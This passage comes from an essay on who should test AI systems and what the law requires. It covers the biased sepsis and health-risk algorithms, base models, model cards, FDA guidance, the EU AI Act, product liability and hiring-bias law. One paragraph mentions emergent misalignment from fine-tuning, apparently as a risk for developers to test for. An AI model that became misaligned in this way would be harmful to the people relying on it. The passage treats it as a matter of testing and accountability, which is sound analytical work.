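Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get extra help, even though the patients and the unequal society they lived in stayed the same. The developer chose to predict costs, which made some sense because one aim of the programme was to save money, but that choice needed to be justified.

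The defence is stronger when no better label exists. For example, engineers cannot recover the crimes missing from police records, which is why Raji and colleagues consider many predictive policing tools practically impossible. But a developer can still decline to build the system, or tell buyers what its scores measure.

### Who could have found the faults, and when

Epic tested its sepsis model, so Epic is harder to blame than a developer who tested nothing. But Epic knew the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Before the 2018 release, it could have checked how well the model worked before doctors ordered antibiotics, when a warning is most useful. If its records included the times of the orders, Epic could have done this mostly by reanalyzing data it already had. Epic owes an explanation of why it relied on a less useful measure. It is less clear whether Epic is also to blame for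 harm, because the validation studies measured missed cases, not whether patients did worse as a result.

Each hospital could also have found the problem by using its own records. The Michigan researchers did so with hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and published their results in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, so no single test by Epic could have replaced such checks. Yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them. A large teaching hospital has little excuse for this, but a small one may have no statistician and too few sepsis cases, and could reasonably expect the vendor to help.

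Responsibility shifted further towards hospitals once the results were public. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025. A hospital that uses the original without ever checking how well it works there is careless, but others may not be, since it worked fairly well at some hospitals.

The fault in the health-risk algorithm was harder to spot because even separate error rates for Black and white patients would not have revealed it. Predicting costs was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted costs.

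However, researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Anyone who knew this and asked whether costs were a good measure of need could have foreseen the problem. The developer had insurance records listing diagnoses as well as costs, so it could at least have checked whether people with the same score were equally ill. The hospital had the scores, laboratory results and patients' own reports of their race for 2013 to 2015, which were enough to find the bias. It is less fair to single out one company because the entire industry made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that the industry was careful enough.

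Human review didn't correct the problem. Doctors made the final decision about many patients, and 19.2% of those who entered the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. So a developer can't assume that a professional who sees the score will notice what is wrong with it.

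### Building on someone else's model

Many developers now start from a large model that another company has trained, and adapt it to their own product. Cooper and colleagues call this a recursive version of the many-hands problem, because the base model is itself the work of many people. The supplier designs the base model for general use, but the developer needs it for one purpose, and this mismatch can lead to harm. If the supplier hasn't made clear what the model is suitable for, Cooper and colleagues think the supplier may be partly to blame.

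Research from 2025 and 2026 shows why neither the supplier nor the developer can do all the testing. Only the supplier can search its training text for benchmark questions. A developer who chose Baidu's ERNIE base model for its reported scores could not easily have known how much leaked questions had raised those scores. But the developer could have tested the model on private examples of its own task.

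Emergent misalignment is a harder case. It arises from fine-tuning, so tests of the base model won't reveal it, and tests of only the new task may miss it. Developers who fine-tune a model are in the best position to find it, because they made the change and have the finished model. But a supplier that sells fine-tuning as a service sees many such projects, and it can warn customers about the risk and give them general tests to run.

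A sensible division of responsibility follows from who has the information and who can act on it.

| Party | What it knows or controls | What it should check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the base model | The original training data and the model's general behaviour | Contamination, known weaknesses and the effects of common kinds of fine-tuning |
| Developer of the product | The added data, the instructions and the intended use | The finished system on its own task, and its behaviour outside that task |
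| Deployer | The local cases, the settings and what staff do with the output | Accuracy on local cases, and changes over time |

These duties overlap, so more than one party may be to blame for the same injury. A hospital's failure to run its local test doesn't excuse a developer who never tested the product. Dividing the duties also depends on each party telling the next what it has found. If a supplier replaces the base model without notice, the developer's tests no longer apply to the product its customers are using, and the supplier may be the only one who knows.

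## What laws and professional standards require developers to test

Professional codes and laws set out in writing some of the duties that follow from the moral argument from due care. Most require developers to look for errors and bias, but very few specify a number of test cases, an acceptable error rate or which groups to check.

### The ACM Code of Ethics

ACM (2018), a professional society for people who work in computing, warns in its code of ethics that well-intended actions can cause harm, even when they are part of someone's assigned duties. The code requires those responsible to undo or reduce the harm as far as they can. Engineers therefore have this obligation even if they meant well or were following an employer's instructions.

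Under the code, developers should also work to prevent harm by following generally accepted best practices, evaluating systems thoroughly and taking "extraordinary care" to identify risks in machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it.

The code doesn't specify any test. A duty to follow accepted practice is only as strict as the practice, and an entire industry once accepted medical costs as a measure of medical need. The code partly addresses this by requiring professionals to see that somebody develops proper standards of care where none exist for systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as those in healthcare.

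ACM can take action against members who violate the code, but developers don't have to be members to build and sell a model, whereas doctors need a licence to practise.

### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a one- or two-page document that reports what a model is for and how well it works. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers publish one with every model they release. The card should list suitable and unsuitable uses, describe the test data and give error rates with margins of error, including separate rates for combinations of groups and conditions such as poor lighting. Details of the training data are desirable but optional, because companies may treat them as confidential.

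One of the paper's examples is a card for a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The results by age and sex show that the network's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men. But the training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the card doesn't show how well the network would work on photographs from elsewhere.

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a similar document for data. A dataset's creators answer questions such as whether the sample represents some larger set and how they checked, how many members of each subpopulation the dataset contains, whether any records are related or redundant, and whether anyone verified the labels. A developer who read honest answers would learn that a loan file contains only accepted applicants, or that a hospital archive has five scans from each patient.

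Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet doesn't verify what a dataset contains, and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever wrote it.

Most of the evidence on how well developers fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where they share models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards from October 2022. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. The figures for datasets come from a study by Georgia Kapitsaki, as summarised in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

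| What the researchers examined | What they looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 32,111 model cards, 2022 | A section on evaluation | 15.4% |
| 32,111 model cards, 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | A section on evaluation | 47.0% |
| 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Any safety information | 75.2% |
| 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Any mention of harmful bias | 36.6% |
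| 11,682 cards of popular datasets | A description of the source data | 3.5% |
| 11,682 cards of popular datasets | A section on bias and limitations | 6.8% |

The rows for 2022 and 2026 don't show a trend, because the researchers looked for different things. The 2026 figures are also on the high side, because a single relevant keyword counted as a mention of bias. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe any test. Liang and colleagues found that developers who did report results tended to give one average for the whole test set.

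The largest AI companies also disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies' transparency out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the least transparent areas. The index added new criteria and new companies that year, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

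### Medical devices

Medical regulators have described good testing in more detail than most other regulators. In October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued its own final version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) report in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* that its principles are practically identical to the originals.

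Under the 2021 principles, developers should keep training and test data appropriately independent and consider every possible source of dependence, including the patient, the site and how staff collected the data. They should also use data that represent the intended patients, test the model on important subgroups, guard against overfitting and monitor the model after release.

A team that followed the principle on independence would put all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set. It would also have to consider whether its network could recognise hospitals, as the pneumonia networks did. But the principles don't require external validation, so a company could decide that new patients from the same hospitals were independent enough. The principles are also guidance, not law, and the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* says they "can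 inform" good practice.

Companies need the FDA's permission to sell most AI devices, but they usually get it by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyses heart scans, points out that this clearance does not certify that a device benefits patients or that competing devices give the same results.

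Public records suggest that many devices reach the market without the recommended tests, or at least without published results. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices. They found no report of testing at more than one site for 93 of the devices, and only 17 summaries that mentioned considering how well the device worked for different demographic groups.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a more recent review, covers radiology software and includes both published studies and companies' own evidence. Of 545 validation studies, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 83 reported how well the software worked for any such group. Only 77 did both, so in 315 studies the researchers had counted patients by group but published no separate results. Some groups may have been too small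 for a useful estimate, but the researchers could still have published the results with margins of error, so that hospitals would know how little evidence there was.

Japan's records show a similar gap. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the 20 products it examined came with accuracy figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results for different makes of scanner. One program detected 65% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's. The review used product leaflets, so the companies may have run tests that they didn't publish, but hospitals can't use unpublished results to choose between products.

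### The EU AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets binding duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The table summarises the main testing duties, as adopted in 2024.

| Article | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance |
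| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors; examine the data for bias |
| 13 | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and maintain it throughout the system's life |

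Article 10 covers test data as well as training data, so randomly splitting a biased dataset may not satisfy it. A bank that has records only of accepted applicants would have to consider whether they represent everyone the model will score. The Act has no formula for "sufficiently representative", so the bank might argue that its records were good enough. A regulator could reply that they leave out the people the bank used to reject, who are the ones for whom a mistaken refusal matters.

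A developer needs data on ethnicity to measure error by ethnicity, but EU privacy law normally forbids companies to process such data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally made a narrow exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this year's amendments extend the legal basis for some of this work.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt until their makers significantly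 change the design. A company could therefore release a system shortly before the deadline and avoid these duties for years.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that providers of these models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A summary may suggest where a model's text came from, but nobody can search it for benchmark questions, so it's of little use for detecting contamination.

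### The EU Product Liability Directive

Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but an injured person seeking compensation needs liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to an official correction published in May. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

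Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A missed tumour would therefore count against a cancer detector, though it might not be enough to prove a defect.

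Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult for a patient, so the directive makes it easier in several ways. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court has to presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
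- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Even if none of these applies, a patient may find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link despite the disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex. The court must then presume the defect, the link or both if the patient shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

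Suppose the disclosed results show that a skin cancer detector missed 8% of cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin, and the company never warned its users. A dark-skinned patient whose cancer it missed would have strong evidence of a defect. If the company never ran the test, there would be no such result to disclose. The patient would then do better if a safety rule had required the test, because breaking that rule could itself lead the court to presume a defect. The AI Act's duties will probably count as such rules once they apply, so postponing them may also have made claims harder to win in the meantime. (Medical device law already requires some clinical evidence.)

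The company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the company had heard of the relevant test. A developer could hardly use this defence today for a network that relied on hospital markers, because researchers described that problem in 2018. Member states may remove the defence for some kinds of product.

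Under two other provisions, a hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, and the developer can't exclude its liability in a contract. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, so someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model usually has no claim under it. It also doesn't apply to free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

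### Hiring software in the United States

US discrimination law can cover some of the harm that the EU directive leaves out. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched test of this doctrine for AI. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

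In 2024, the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may have acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has also refused to dismiss claims under California law.

The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to reject further group claims that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. It also says the disputed features came from two companies and learned from different data, and that each customer configures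 them separately. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

Workday's point about configuration is serious because the same software could have different effects at different employers. But it also means that the supplier and the employer each need to test. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

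New York City requires a test in advance. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They also have to publish a summary of the results. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group g:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ selected}}{\text{share selected in the group with the highest rate}}.$$

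If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio is more exact than "appropriate accuracy", but the law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, although the figure may then help someone sue. The ratio also doesn't measure error, so a tool that chose the best-qualified men and a random sample of women, at equal rates, would get a perfect score of 1. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the three grounds in Mobley's lawsuit.

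Compliance appears to be poor. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders can't tell. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation but are unlikely to deter employers who don't expect anyone to check.

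### Whether the rules are too vague, too costly or too easy to satisfy

A developer could describe almost any error rate as "appropriate". No single figure would suit both a sepsis model and a program that reads handwriting, because their noise floors and the consequences of a mistake are so different. Regulators could instead prescribe a method, for example by requiring developers to name the important groups and the largest acceptable margin of error before testing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, describes a diagnostic tool that is 92% accurate overall but only 74% accurate in one subgroup. Measuring that 74% to within five points takes about 300 cases from the subgroup, which is reasonable to ask of a company that wants to diagnose those patients.

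Companies may also produce documents without doing the work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million Hugging Face cards, along with discussions and records of changes, and found just over 1,500 items that mentioned the AI Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible, not how the developer had complied. Most shared models aren't high-risk systems, so the small number isn't evidence of widespread violations. But most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will be allowed to assess their own compliance, and similar statements may well appear in those assessments, where they matter more. Even then, the documents have some value, because a regulator or court can compare a written claim with the evidence behind it.

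Small firms may struggle to pay for testing and documentation. Liang and colleagues had an expert write detailed model cards for 42 existing models, which took about 40 minutes each. Testing costs far more than this if a company has to obtain scans from new hospitals and pay doctors to label them. The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms, and the liability directive lets a small software supplier agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't recover compensation costs from it, but neither measure makes testing cheaper. Exempting small firms from testing would be hard to justify, because their models can injure people just as badly. Publicly funded test sets that many firms could share would be a better solution.

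Outside researchers gain little from most of these rules. Authorities can demand data under the AI Act, and injured people can seek evidence under the liability directive, but a researcher who suspects a fault has no similar right. Companies have good reasons to keep their data private, since the data may contain trade secrets or patients' records, and published test cases may end up in the training data of later models. These reasons don't justify keeping independent testers out, because a laboratory can hold its own confidential test set and run a company's model on it, as the National Physical Laboratory did with the face recognition software that British police use.
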